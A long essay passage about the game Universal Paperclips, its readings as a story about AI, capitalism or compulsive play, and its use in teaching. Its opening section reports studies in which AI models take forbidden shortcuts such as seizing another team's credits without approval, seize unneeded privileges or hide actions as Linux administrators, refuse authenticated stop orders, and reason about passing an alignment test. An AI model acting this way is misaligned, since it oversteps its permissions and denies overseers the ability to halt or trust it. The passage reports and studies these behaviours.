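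*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In one job, a team is running out of cloud computing credits. The model is supposed to scale down services and ask for an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without approval. Each model did every job in eight versions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 attempts. The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

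The eight versions were there to show what makes the shortcut tempting:

| Change to the job | Effect on the rate of shortcuts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Describing success as critical | 0.0 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

These results support the basic idea behind instrumental convergence, that an agent is more likely to take a step when it is useful for reaching a goal. The models took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts when the official procedure was open and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Telling them that a great deal depended on the job made no difference. Players of Universal Paperclips face a similar choice when the milestones for Trust get too far apart, and they start buying gifts.

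The models were less single-minded than the players, though. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the users' interests, and in 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 attempts at the blocked version. Reminding them of the policy, which a paperclip maximizer would have ignored, cut this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

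*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave the models more power to abuse. Seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer across 2,800 tasks, and a judging model looked for actions such as taking unneeded privileges or hiding what they had done. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rate for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started on jobs that nobody had assigned and guessed the instructions from the jobs' names. Azarm and colleagues attributed much of this to confusion.

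In half of the runs, the models read that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. If they had a strong drive to survive, the threat should have made them seek power more often. The rate of power-seeking was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% with no added pressure, though the numbers are too small to show that the threat reduced it. Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat. When its pass rate fell to 69%, it went back to repair earlier tasks and openly gave the threshold as its reason.

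The models resisted much more when told to stop work. When a message with the correct security code told them to abandon the task, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. This looks like the resistance to a change of goal that Bostrom predicted in 2003, but the models gave a different reason. They doubted that the message was genuine, and Claude took it for a trick by someone who had stolen the code. Such caution might be reasonable where such tricks are common, but it also blocks a supervisor who really needs to stop the machine.

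All these tests are too short and limited to settle whether an AI would pursue power as far as catastrophe. The models could gain only some cloud credits or a better pass rate, which wouldn't have let them disempower anybody. Low rates in a sandbox also don't rule out the kind of escape that had become news by 2026. And an AI as patient as the one in Universal Paperclips would pass, because it would see that behaving well was the best way to get more power later. The models tested probably weren't that patient, since some of them took forbidden shortcuts for very little gain. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts out of 1,680 in which a model clearly suspected a test, though a model might suspect one without writing it down. In one of the 11, a Gemini model whose official route was blocked explained why it obeyed the rules: "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment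 test."

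## Is the game about AI, capitalism or compulsive play?

Many critics have been more interested in what Universal Paperclips shows about companies, slot machines and their own habits than in what it shows about future machines. When an interviewer from PCGamesInsider.biz suggested that the game depicts the ultimate conclusion of consumerism, Lantz agreed that "all of those themes are in there", though he had no specific message in mind. He said he was interested in the relationship between what people can do and what they should do. That could apply to AI, business and much else, so each reading has to be judged against the game itself.

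### A company with one product

The first stage fits the capitalist reading closely. The player buys wire, sets a price, pays for advertising and puts the profits into more machines. GamesBeat's reviewer mentions a hostile takeover of the competition and an upgrade called Full Monopoly, and describes the cures for baldness and cancer as boxes to check on the way to more paperclips. As Rhizome points out, the stock market brings in money far faster than selling clips does, so a company that began by making something useful ends up relying on trading for its income.

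The AI also treats its supervisors much as a company might treat its regulators. They limit its growth, and when its good works no longer win enough Trust, it pays them for more.

The player's company has no staff. Pacific Standard's writer notes that machines in clicker games are often named after properties such as factories, as though owning one were enough to get work done. The company's customers appear only as a demand figure, and the essay in Vice describes an imagined world where demand is at 30,000%, with paperclip houses and paperclip religions.

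A writer in Pacific Standard calls corporations "real-life paperclip machines" and argues that a company watches its share price as the player watches the clip count, ignoring what happens to everyone else. The writer adds that clicker games leave out the customers, who in real life are the public and keep paying companies to disrupt their lives. Another critic, quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, describes financial markets as "a distributed intelligence we can't control" that is already taking over the planet.

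But profit and paperclips are different goals. By the rule inferred earlier from one early screen, demand in percent is 8 divided by the price in dollars, and each clip uses 1.6 cents' worth of wire. Suppose the company sells one clip for each percentage point of demand:

| Price | Clips sold | Revenue | Cost of wire | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 80 | $8.00 | $1.28 | $6.72 |
| $0.25 | 32 | $8.00 | $0.51 | $7.49 |
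| $0.50 | 16 | $8.00 | $0.26 | $7.74 |

A company maximizing only profit would keep raising the price and selling fewer clips. An AI maximizing only paperclips would make 80 rather than 16, though it would also need some profit to buy machines to make more later. Rhizome's writer calls the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and found that players have to train themselves early on to put paperclips ahead of wealth.

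After the AI releases the HypnoDrones, nobody buys the clips. At the end, the AI turns its own factories into more clips, whereas a company that was closing down would sell its factories. Pacific Standard's writer misses this ending and describes an AI that never stops, with probes that go on fighting forever. The mistake makes the AI look more like capital, which has no natural point at which to stop growing.

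### Corporations as slow AIs

Two science fiction writers argued in December 2017, two months after the game's release, that corporations already behave like maximizers. Lantz had named one of them, Ted Chiang, among the storytellers he thought about when plotting the game.

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists believe in such a machine because they work for companies that behave like it. He describes startups as trying to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly, whatever the side effects. People who warn about AI say that nobody could switch the machine off, which Chiang compares to how little governments regulate the internet.

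Chiang says the strawberry AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. Most adults can do this, but he thinks corporations can't. The people who run them presumably can, he says, but under capitalism they get no reward for it and learn to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. He wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but he doesn't want to abolish it.

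In a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig, Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" because they are artificial, pursue goals, and replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. In his account, Tesla maximizes batteries and SpaceX maximizes the payload it puts into orbit. But a company that doesn't make money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one, so every company has to pursue revenue whatever its official purpose, which Stross recognizes as instrumental convergence.

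In his largest example, he argues that the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries together form something like a paperclip maximizer. Accidents, a side effect of selling cars, kill about 1.25 million people a year.

Stross's version fits the first stage of the game better than Chiang's. Chiang's companies pursue growth and market share for their own sake, while the player's AI pursues paperclips and needs money only to make them. Stross blurs this difference when he also calls revenue the "paperclip-maximizer goal" that all companies share. The AI stops using money as soon as it is no longer useful, which companies can't do because they always need it.

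People still make the comparison. In *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, Mishra (2025) describes Stross's talk as one of the few pieces of writing that made him rethink things.

### What a company can't discard

A company depends on people in ways that the player's AI eventually doesn't. However large it grows, a company needs customers to pay it, workers to run it and laws to protect its property and contracts. Demand is a company's reason to produce anything, but Schmalzer calls public demand a "throttle" on the AI's production. The AI needs customers only until the HypnoDrones make them unnecessary.

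A commenter in MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future* (2018), a discussion of Stross's talk, argued that corporations have to adapt to society and to one another, whereas a maximizer's goal has no connection to anything outside itself. This is right about the goal, which never changes in the game, but the AI constantly adjusts its methods in response to people. It lowers its price when clips pile up, and it cures diseases when it needs Trust.

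Chiang and Stross concede part of this reply. Chiang accepts that corporations don't run themselves. Stross observes that they have several aims at once, including those of whoever runs them, and that the law can restrain them. Regulation, for example, gave cars seat belts and crumple zones. Companies also have limited lifespans. By Stross's figures, a typical member of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 now.

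But Stross doubts that these restraints are enough. Regulators often come from the industry they oversee and go on helping it. Rules also arrive late. Uber had eight years to spread around the world before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Companies' need for workers may shrink too, as they automate more and more of the work once done entirely by people.

Companies depend on people to varying degrees, and Stross gives good reasons to think that this dependence can weaken. A company that bribes its regulators and automates its factories becomes somewhat more like the player's AI. But it still needs customers, whereas the AI no longer needs them by the end of the first stage.

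### The machine zone

Critics who read the game as being about compulsion focus on the player. *Addiction by Design*, by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas to describe what slot-machine gamblers call the "machine zone", a trance in which they lose awareness of their worries, other people and even their own bodies. Schüll found that gambling addicts play to keep playing, and that winning matters mainly because it lets them continue. MIT News describes Mollie, a hotel worker who spent whole paychecks on video poker in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance for more money to play.

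Schmalzer argues that incremental games put players into a similar state. The count goes up in a steady rhythm but also faster and faster, which keeps the excitement from wearing off. Eventually the excitement becomes normal and the player goes numb, so Schmalzer reads "number" as "numb-er". He points out that Forbes, The Verge and TouchArcade all mentioned addiction in their headlines about the game.

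The player also has less and less to do. Machines take over the clicking early on, and the count rises even when the player has left the room. Schmalzer suggests that it is then hard to tell whether the person or the computer is playing.

Schmalzer builds on the critic Ted Friedman's idea that video games make players "think like a computer". To play any video game well, you have to learn the rules in its code. Most games disguise this. In Super Mario Bros., you follow the software's rules while appearing to run through a magical kingdom as a plumber. In Universal Paperclips, the character is a computer too, so the disguise largely disappears. The AI makes paperclips because its program requires it, and the player makes them because the game's rules do. Schmalzer concludes that both become the paperclip maximizer.

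Schmalzer then qualifies this. A computer has no use for a screen, a mouse or labeled buttons, which are there so that a person can follow what is going on. The player sees only a translation of the computer's processing. Removing the interface wouldn't bring the player any closer to that processing, because nobody could play the game without it. Schmalzer therefore thinks that the game's real subject is the connection between player and computer, including how computers encourage certain habits of thought and how people come to depend on them.

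The qualification is also needed because a gambler in the zone, like Mollie, wants to keep playing, while a paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips. At the end of the game, someone who plays only to keep playing should accept the Drifters' offer of exile because it starts the game again, but a maximizer may have reason to refuse.

Many players refuse because they want to see how the story ends, which fits neither model. Their trance is also less complete than a gambler's, because Universal Paperclips keeps interrupting it. A player who runs out of wire or memory has to stop watching the numbers and work out what went wrong.

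### Can a manipulative game criticize manipulation?

While playing the game, Nic Reuben kept asking himself why he was still making paperclips. In his essay for New Normative, he asks whether "manipulative mechanics" can ever succeed as a comment on themselves, since people who play a clicker as a joke are still playing it. He suggests asking the publishers of paid idle games whether money from ironic players is worth any less.

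Reuben borrows an example from the game theorist and designer Jesper Juul, who once showed an audience a slide inviting them to compete to send the most money to his PayPal account during the talk. The audience laughed, and Reuben thinks the joke worked because it was partly true, since calling something a win makes people want it even if it has no value in itself. He explains honor in Universal Paperclips the same way. Machines have no reason to care about honor, but players collect it because the game rewards them for it.

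Cow Clicker, the satire that many people played in earnest, is the standard precedent for the objection. In 2011 Bogost started a countdown to the end of the game and let players pay to delay it, and they spent about $700. When the time ran out, the cows vanished, but players could still click the empty spaces. One player complained that the game was no longer fun, and Bogost replied that it hadn't been very fun before.

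Cow Clicker is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Bogost and Lantz wanted opposite things from their players. When Lantz suggested ways to make Cow Clicker more fun, Bogost told him, "no, that's the point, Frank." Bogost's satire worked only if people saw that the game was empty, so players who enjoyed it had missed the point, but Lantz needs players to enjoy his game. He told Y Combinator that he wanted to make "something that truly hypnotizes you", and he describes a "double movement" of falling into a game and then leaning back from it.

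Lantz compares playing a clicker game to looking at a painting. People usually look at things while busy with something else, but in front of a painting they only look, and may notice how looking works. He wants a clicker to make players notice the urge to make a number go up, so that they recognize it when they check their bank account or Twitter. He also thinks that art needs some distance from what it depicts. For example, a painting of a horse doesn't need to be fed, so the viewer is free to think about horses.

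Universal Paperclips also differs from the games it resembles. It has no microtransactions and, as 50 Years of Text Games points out, it comes to a definite end. Cow Clicker sold a currency that let players skip the six-hour wait between clicks, and Cookie Clicker has no set end. Someone absorbed in Lantz's browser game loses some hours but no money, and Lantz gains nothing by keeping them playing.

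These facts are a better reply to the charge of exploitation than to Reuben's question, because a game can let people stop playing without making them think. The ending is also optional, since a player who keeps accepting exile can go on forever. The paid mobile version is even advertised as compulsive, with the tagline "You won't be able to stop", though players pay only once.

Reuben was absorbed by the game but also reflected on it. He got hooked, finished it while writing his essay, and didn't regret the time. He distinguishes compelling play from techniques designed to exploit players, and considers Lantz's game "the good kind". As a critic, he had a professional reason to reflect, so his experience doesn't show that most players do. But it does show that, contrary to the objection, a manipulative game can make someone think about manipulation.

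In the game's story, the HypnoDrones manipulate people by hypnotizing them without their consent, whereas Lantz wants to hypnotize people who have agreed to it. Rhizome's writer doubts that an AI would need the drones, because a clever one would see humans as a resource and could put them to work just by giving them something to click.

### Wanting anything at all

The Vice essay interprets the ending as being about desire in general. Whenever the AI expands, it produces Drifters, which oppose its goal. Since the AI can't pursue its goal without creating these enemies, the essay concludes that pursuing any goal partly frustrates it. It also argues that anyone who devotes everything to a goal will run out of the means to pursue it.

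The Emperor of Drift tells the AI that "now you too must face the Drift" and offers it exile. The essay interprets accepting exile as an admission that the goal was arbitrary and mattered only for the satisfaction of pursuing it. The player can then treat the goal as a game and enjoy never finishing it. A player who refuses has to destroy the machines that made success possible. At that point, the essay argues, growth and self-improvement hinder the goal they had always served.

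The essay extends this to institutions, arguing that the markets people build for prosperity impoverish them and the governments they build for safety victimize them. The writer calls extreme optimization a kind of addiction because it begins with a reasonable desire and ends by working against it.

The claim that all goals defeat themselves is too strong. Someone who wants a glass of water can drink one and stop. The argument works better for goals with no stopping point, but even there the AI is a poor example, because it has turned all the matter it could reach into paperclips and so has succeeded completely by its own standard. Only someone who also wanted to go on having goals would find this sad. The Emperor's promise of "meaning and purpose" therefore means more to the player than it would to a maximizer. A maximizer might accept exile to make more paperclips, but not just to have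 something to do.

The essay is more convincing as an account of how the ending feels to a person. The player has spent hours building the machines and has to click to destroy each one.

### Which readings compete?

The AI and capitalism readings conflict only if one is supposed to replace the other. Chiang comes close to replacing the AI reading when he argues that fears of superintelligence reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and that Silicon Valley has created "a devil in their own image". Pacific Standard's writer similarly holds that clicker games are about how people live now and don't prepare anybody for life under AI.

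Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, accepts that corporations and superintelligent AIs both optimize for something other than human values, as do evolution and electoral politics. But Alexander denies that this similarity makes AI any less dangerous. He argues that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that this doesn't show fusion power is impossible. He also points out that the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

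Several of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that his real subject was capitalism. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang does make two arguments about AI. One is that a superintelligence could take almost any form, such as a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. Minsky's machine was that kind of mathematician, and it consumed the Earth to prove a theorem. The other is that a superintelligent AI ought to have the insight to see that it was doing harm. Alexander's example of Facebook suggests that an AI could see this and carry on. Facebook's employees know that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

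Capitalism could also be a cause of dangerous AI. In an interview with Scientific American, the historian Jill Lepore reads Chiang as saying that robots would behave like this only because the people who program them run corporations that behave the same way. The game's story fits the idea that business pressure is partly to blame, since the AI starts out working for a paperclip company. But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on who builds the machine, so a charity's AI would have the same reasons to acquire money and computing power.

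The compulsion reading is compatible with either of the others because it concerns the game's effect on the player. It explains little of the story, though, since a game about cookies can be just as hard to stop playing. The capitalism reading explains the first stage in the most detail, including why the takeover begins in the marketing department, but it explains much less once money disappears. Only the AI reading covers the whole plot, from the supervisors' Trust to the dismantling of the last processor.

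The desire reading is the hardest to reconcile with the criticism in the other readings. If pursuing any goal leads to ruin, the designers of slot machines are no more to blame than anyone else, and companies can't do much better by changing how they behave. The Vice writer softens this by adding that people can try to keep such systems under control. Chiang goes further and wants companies to reconsider their goals before they have used everything up, which makes sense only if some goals don't lead to the ending of Universal Paperclips.

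## How is the game used in teaching, and do players learn from it?

Universal Paperclips is easy to assign because it is free and takes less than a day to play. But few teachers seem to have published accounts of using it, and those accounts contain little about how students responded.

### In courses, schools and museums

The clearest case of the game's use in teaching is a spring course at Stanford, in computer science and philosophy, on whether AI systems can be moral agents. *How to make a moral agent* (Moore and Gottlieb, 2026) outlines the course. Their slides for it, titled *Alignment*, link to the game just after quoting Alan Turing's prediction that machines would one day take control. The game isn't on the reading list, and Moore and Gottlieb don't record whether students played it or what they thought of it.

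Later slides present a classroom game that needs no computer. Students receive an instruction for an AI, such as "Make the worst-off as well-off as possible." A Red Team looks for a way to follow it literally that has a bad result. For example, they might propose killing the worst-off, leaving only people who are better off. A Blue Team rewrites the instruction to prevent such results while keeping the original intention. The class also discusses decisions that bind everyone who comes later, such as launching satellites that permanently fill the night sky with Harry Potter spoilers.

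Universal Paperclips is on neither of two course schedules from Critical Videogame Studies, though both include another browser game, Bennett Foddy's QWOP. The *2025 Course Schedule* (2025) had University of Chicago students play Cookie Clicker, also a clicker game, in a week on labour and neoliberalism. The *2022 Course Schedule* (2022) asked students to design games about the apocalypse and suggested AI uprisings as a topic.

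A blog post from Cary Academy, a school, retells the paperclip story without mentioning the game. A company that sells assessment tools uses the game to warn teachers. Its blog post, titled *Universal Paperclips*, quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The writer worries that AI could turn school assessment into a paperclip machine.

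The Misalignment Museum, which opened in San Francisco in the spring of 2023, used physical exhibits to teach the same subject. Mission Local's *SF Mission's Misalignment Museum spotlights AI risks* (2023) describes a group of Spam cans with mechanical hands typing out a story composed by an AI. Another exhibit was a sculpture of two people embracing, made entirely of paperclips. The curator told NDTV that the public finds things it can see or feel more accessible than debates on Twitter. Unlike visitors to a sculpture, who see only the outcome, players of the game make the decisions that lead to it.

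In *Universal Perspective Machines*, an article for the magazine of Israel's Utopia festival, Moran (2020) recommends the game for a different purpose. He thinks clicker games can help people live with numbers too large to imagine, such as national budgets or coronavirus deaths.

### What players can learn without a teacher

Games are best at teaching what players experience themselves. A player who has stayed up late to build one more factory knows how strongly an arbitrary goal can motivate someone, and doesn't need it explained.

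Exponential growth is harder to learn from the game than it looks. Moran points out that all the numbers in a clicker look alike, so a player who squints at the screen can't tell a hundred cookies from a billion. A teacher could find out what students noticed by asking how long the probes take to explore the rest of the universe once they have explored 1% of it. The time is surprisingly short because only about seven doublings remain.

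Lantz told Y Combinator that getting good at a difficult game makes players step back and ask what they are doing wrong. Universal Paperclips does this too, when the wire runs out or the memory is too small. But the player is then asking how to make more paperclips, and can finish the game without questioning that goal.

Play alone also can't show why different goals call for similar means, because the game has only one goal. Players learn that Trust, memory and money help them make paperclips. To see that these would help with almost any goal, they have to compare paperclips with something else. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an entry on a reference site that covers AI alignment, compares paperclips with diamonds. An AI that maximizes diamonds would use much the same strategies as one that maximizes paperclips, so a strategy that isn't specific to paperclips probably serves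 many other goals too.

Players can't find out where the AI's goal came from either, so a teacher has to explain that a wrong goal can come from training as well as from a badly worded request. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* gives an example in which John asks an AI called Mary for ten paperclips. Mary ignores him and makes a huge number, because some quirk of her design and training left her with a liking for making them. The essay calls this inner misalignment, as distinct from outer misalignment, which is a failure to ask for the right thing.

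Without this explanation, people can come away with a slightly wrong idea. Moran describes Bostrom's machine as the manager of a paperclip company trying to maximize its return. This fits the first stage of the game, but Bostrom's 2003 paper has no company. In *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, McDonald finds the paperclip maximizer compelling but warns that such examples need care when the audience is new to the subject or sceptical.

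### A lesson that stops before the HypnoDrones

The untested outline below adds the comparison that the game lacks. Everyday AI's *3.1 Unanticipated Consequences of Technology Lesson* offers a workable timetable for a 50-minute class, with 5 minutes to open, 30 for the main activity, and 15 for a wrap-up that ends with a question students answer before they leave.

The first stage is too long to play in class, so students play it at home and stop when the project to release the HypnoDrones appears. They can stop there without a pause button because the drones aren't released until the player clicks. The teacher should set a time limit, since Moran warns that clicker games can become compulsive. Students who got stuck should be allowed to work from a classmate's screen.

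In the first five minutes, each student writes down why they wanted Trust. Many will probably write that the next project required it. The teacher asks why they wanted that project, and keeps asking until the answer is paperclips. A typical chain goes from Trust to memory, then to operations, the HypnoDrones, and finally more clips. If someone says that curing cancer was simply a good thing to do, the class can discuss how the AI's supervisors could have distinguished that player from the others.

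The teacher then warns anyone sensitive to flashing images to look away, and releases the drones. Trust and money disappear from the screen, and the teacher asks who misses them.

For the next half hour, the students change the product. In groups, they go through their purchases and decide which they would still make if the AI had a different goal. They might arrive at something like this:

| Purchase | Goal: as many diamonds as possible | Goal: as many digits of pi as possible | Goal: use as few resources as possible |
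|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | Buy carbon instead | Drop | Drop |
| Marketing | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Processors and memory | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Trust | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| HypnoDrones | Keep | Keep | Drop |

Changing to diamonds affects only the raw material. Changing to pi removes the need for a product to sell, yet the AI still wants computing power, people's trust and finally control over anyone who might switch it off. The last column is there so that students don't conclude that every possible goal leads to HypnoDrones. (A sharp group may notice that this AI has a reason to switch itself off.)

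Some students will probably argue that the AI should be kind to people because grateful people would help it make more paperclips. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* compares this argument to telling your boss that giving you a raise would be good for the company. Most goals give an AI a reason to seem nice, which people can mistake for a reason to be nice. The teacher can test the students' argument by asking what the AI should do once it no longer needs help.

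The last fifteen minutes cover where the goal comes from, and Moore and Gottlieb's exercise works well for half of that time. Suppose the Blue Team tells the AI to make only as many paperclips as people want to buy. The Red Team can reply that the AI could use the HypnoDrones to make people want any number. After another round or two, the teacher introduces Mary, who understands every instruction but doesn't care, so better wording no longer helps.

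Before they leave, the students answer a question about a new case, such as what an AI that runs a library might try to get apart from books. A student who answers "more paperclips" has missed the point, while one who answers "the trust of the librarians" has probably understood it.

### Do players take the lessons away?

In December 2018 the podcast host Craig Cannon asked Lantz whether the average player takes such lessons from games. Lantz conceded that this might not be happening. "It's something I want to happen," he said. He said he thinks about these questions mainly by reflecting on games he has played. That is a reasonable way to design a game, but Lantz has designed games for decades, so his experience may differ from the average player's.

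Nobody appears to have published a study that measured what players understood or believed about AI before and after playing *Universal Paperclips*. Researchers have studied other games about AI risk, but mainly to see how people play them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game meant partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. It reports what the people who ran the sessions learned from them.

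In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent. In one example round, the player who chose "unsafe" earned 2.4 and advanced 1.5 steps, while the one who chose "safe" earned 0.6 and advanced 1. A survey afterwards covered the reasons for their choices, what they expected of their opponent and how well they knew game theory, but not whether the race had changed their view of AI.

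The closest before-and-after figures on AI risk come from a public lecture event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of existential risk from AI among 89 people at Harvard rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Most of the 89 had already put the risk at 40% or more before the event, and the study had no comparison group. A higher estimate also doesn't show better understanding, because a frightening story can raise it without explaining why a machine would seek resources.

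Familiarity with the theory is weakly associated with taking the risk more seriously. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation may also run the other way, with worried experts reading more about the theory.

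*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) uses a better measure of understanding. Thirty people played a party game about generative AI for an hour and answered questions before and after it. An accurate answer scored 1, no clear idea scored 0 and a mistaken idea scored −1, so a game that replaces ignorance with a mistaken idea lowers the player's score. This scale would suit Universal Paperclips, since a player could finish it convinced that the danger lies in paperclip companies.

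A game that gets its message across may not change what people do. In a student thesis, Farzad tested Doolhof, a game about checking the output of AI tools. The game made students more aware that checking matters but had limited success in getting them to check. PRIO's *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?* also concludes that military games featuring AI weapons have limited influence on how the public understands them.

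Students may not find the game's scenario believable. A commenter on *How my students think about AI* had taught undergraduates about AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and thought that many of them found it "kind of sci-fi". Students might well feel the same about Universal Paperclips, in which the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones.

Researchers have studied educational games more in other subjects, with mixed results. *Do games work?* pooled ten studies of clinical reasoning, with 931 learners in medicine and related fields, and found an average advantage for games of 1.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical player did better than about 86% of the comparison group.

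However, most of this advantage comes from small studies. It averages 1.53 standard deviations in the six studies with fewer than 100 learners and 0.61 in the four larger ones. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the lower figure is probably nearer the truth. *Game-Based Learning and Gamification in Laparoscopic Skills Education* compared games to no training and found an average effect on surgical skills of about zero. But that comparison included only 95 participants across three studies, and its margin of error ran from −7.14 to 7.06, so the result is almost uninformative.

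*Learning Newtonian mechanics with an intrinsically integrated educational game* (2022) studied a physics game whose players, like those of Universal Paperclips, learn its subject by working within its rules. The roughly 220 players found it fun, but their average test score rose only from 1.66 to 1.87 out of 5.

Enjoyment is a poor guide to how much people learn. In *Comparative value of a simulation by gaming and a traditional teaching method*, nursing students were more satisfied with a training game than with conventional teaching but retained no more from it. Hendriksen, Jakobsen and colleagues, in *Increasing Engagement For Danish Gymnasium Students In The Subject of Fiscal Policy*, similarly found that a game made secondary school students more engaged but made no meaningful difference to what they learned. So players' enthusiasm on MetaFilter isn't evidence that they understood instrumental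 convergence.

People who teach with simulations expect much of the learning to come from the discussion afterwards, or debriefing. *Electronic Feedback Alone Versus Electronic Feedback Plus in-Person Debriefing*, a study of a game for trainee anaesthetists, cites professional standards that treat debriefing as necessary. It also cites the educational theorist David Kolb, who held that adults must reflect on an experience before they absorb its lessons. But it reports experts' concerns that game designers neglect debriefing and that researchers have studied it poorly. *Awareness, Prevention, Detection, and Therapy Applications for Depression and Anxiety*, a review of mental-health games for young people, found that most were used without debriefing.

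The general case for debriefing therefore relies heavily on theory and professional practice. A more specific reason to debrief players of Universal Paperclips is that the game never lets them compare one goal with another.

Some researchers want to build reflection into play. The University of Washington's *How video games can lead people to more meaningful lives* (2025) describes a tool for writing notes during a game, like notes in the margin of a book, and a chatbot that questions players after each session. Both might encourage players to step back and reflect, as Lantz hopes they will.

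A fair test of Universal Paperclips would need at least three groups. The first would play and then have the discussion, the second would only play, and the third would have the same discussion after reading Bostrom's example. If the first and third groups did equally well on the library question some weeks later, playing would have added nothing to the discussion.

### A game with published equations

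*RSI Simulator* (Robinson, 2026) introduces a web game that Robinson made with Justin Wang at the investment firm Paradigm. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up research on AI. The player runs an AI lab and invests labour, computing power and data in research until progress keeps accelerating on its own.

Robinson and Wang, unlike Lantz, took their equations from published research, mainly an economics paper called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They set the numbers "for pedagogy rather than predictive accuracy", so the speeds on the screen aren't a forecast. A separate tool lets users change the numbers and see how much the results depend on them.

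The most important number is an elasticity, which measures how much faster discoveries come as AI becomes more capable. In the simplest version, the rate of progress is proportional to capability raised to the power *e*, so each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − *e*) times as long as the last. If *e* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If it is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, and if it is 0.5, about 41% more.

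Universal Paperclips could leave students expecting growth to continue until the matter runs out. Robinson thinks self-improvement may come in spurts and stop well before any physical limit, because even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for computing power and data. A course could use both games, since Robinson's is about how fast AI might improve and Lantz's is about what it might do with its abilities. Robinson lists what he and Wang learned from the research and from building their tools, but he gives no data on what players learn.

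## Did the game clarify the thought experiment or trivialize it?

Nobody appears to have tested what players learn from Universal Paperclips, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from what the game leads players to notice and from how people have retold Bostrom's example since the game came out.

### The case for clarity

Before 2017, most people's picture of dangerous AI came from stories in which machines turn against humanity. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips reveals why AI could be* names The Terminator, The Matrix and Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". The writer credits Bostrom with seeing that a superintelligence could end humanity without opposing it. The game shows this without stating it. The AI has the same goal from start to finish, so a player who looks back won't find a moment when it turned evil.

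The game also puts the player in the AI's position. A machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories looks insane to a reader of Bostrom's paper, but each step toward that result looks like a sensible purchase to the player. Vice's essay on the game compares Omohundro's drives to the way people optimize in everything from Civilization to Kim Kardashian: Hollywood. Anyone who has hoarded resources in a strategy game in case they were useful later already knows why an agent with some other goal might do the same.

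The game also probably reached more people than Bostrom's paper, which takes up six pages in the second volume of a conference proceedings. The game may have had two million players, and many more people probably read about it. The Vice essay about the game, written for a general audience, explains why an AI's values need not resemble ours, why almost any goal would lead it to seek power, and why programming ethics into a machine is hard when 3,000 years of philosophy haven't produced a system without contradictions. Vice probably wouldn't have run that explanation as a review of a conference paper.

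### The case for trivialization

The joke about office supplies is easier to remember than the argument. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) has a subtitle about how some AIs "might just want to make office equipment", and a picture caption about whether the rule of the robot overlords could "really all be traced back to stationery". Bostrom needed a goal that nobody would defend, but a person who remembers only the silly goal may conclude that the worry is silly too.

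The game is only partly responsible for trivializing the thought experiment. Bostrom called his own paper a cartoonish sketch, and he chose paperclips fourteen years before Lantz did. Lantz added a large audience and several hours of play in which the joke is always on the screen.

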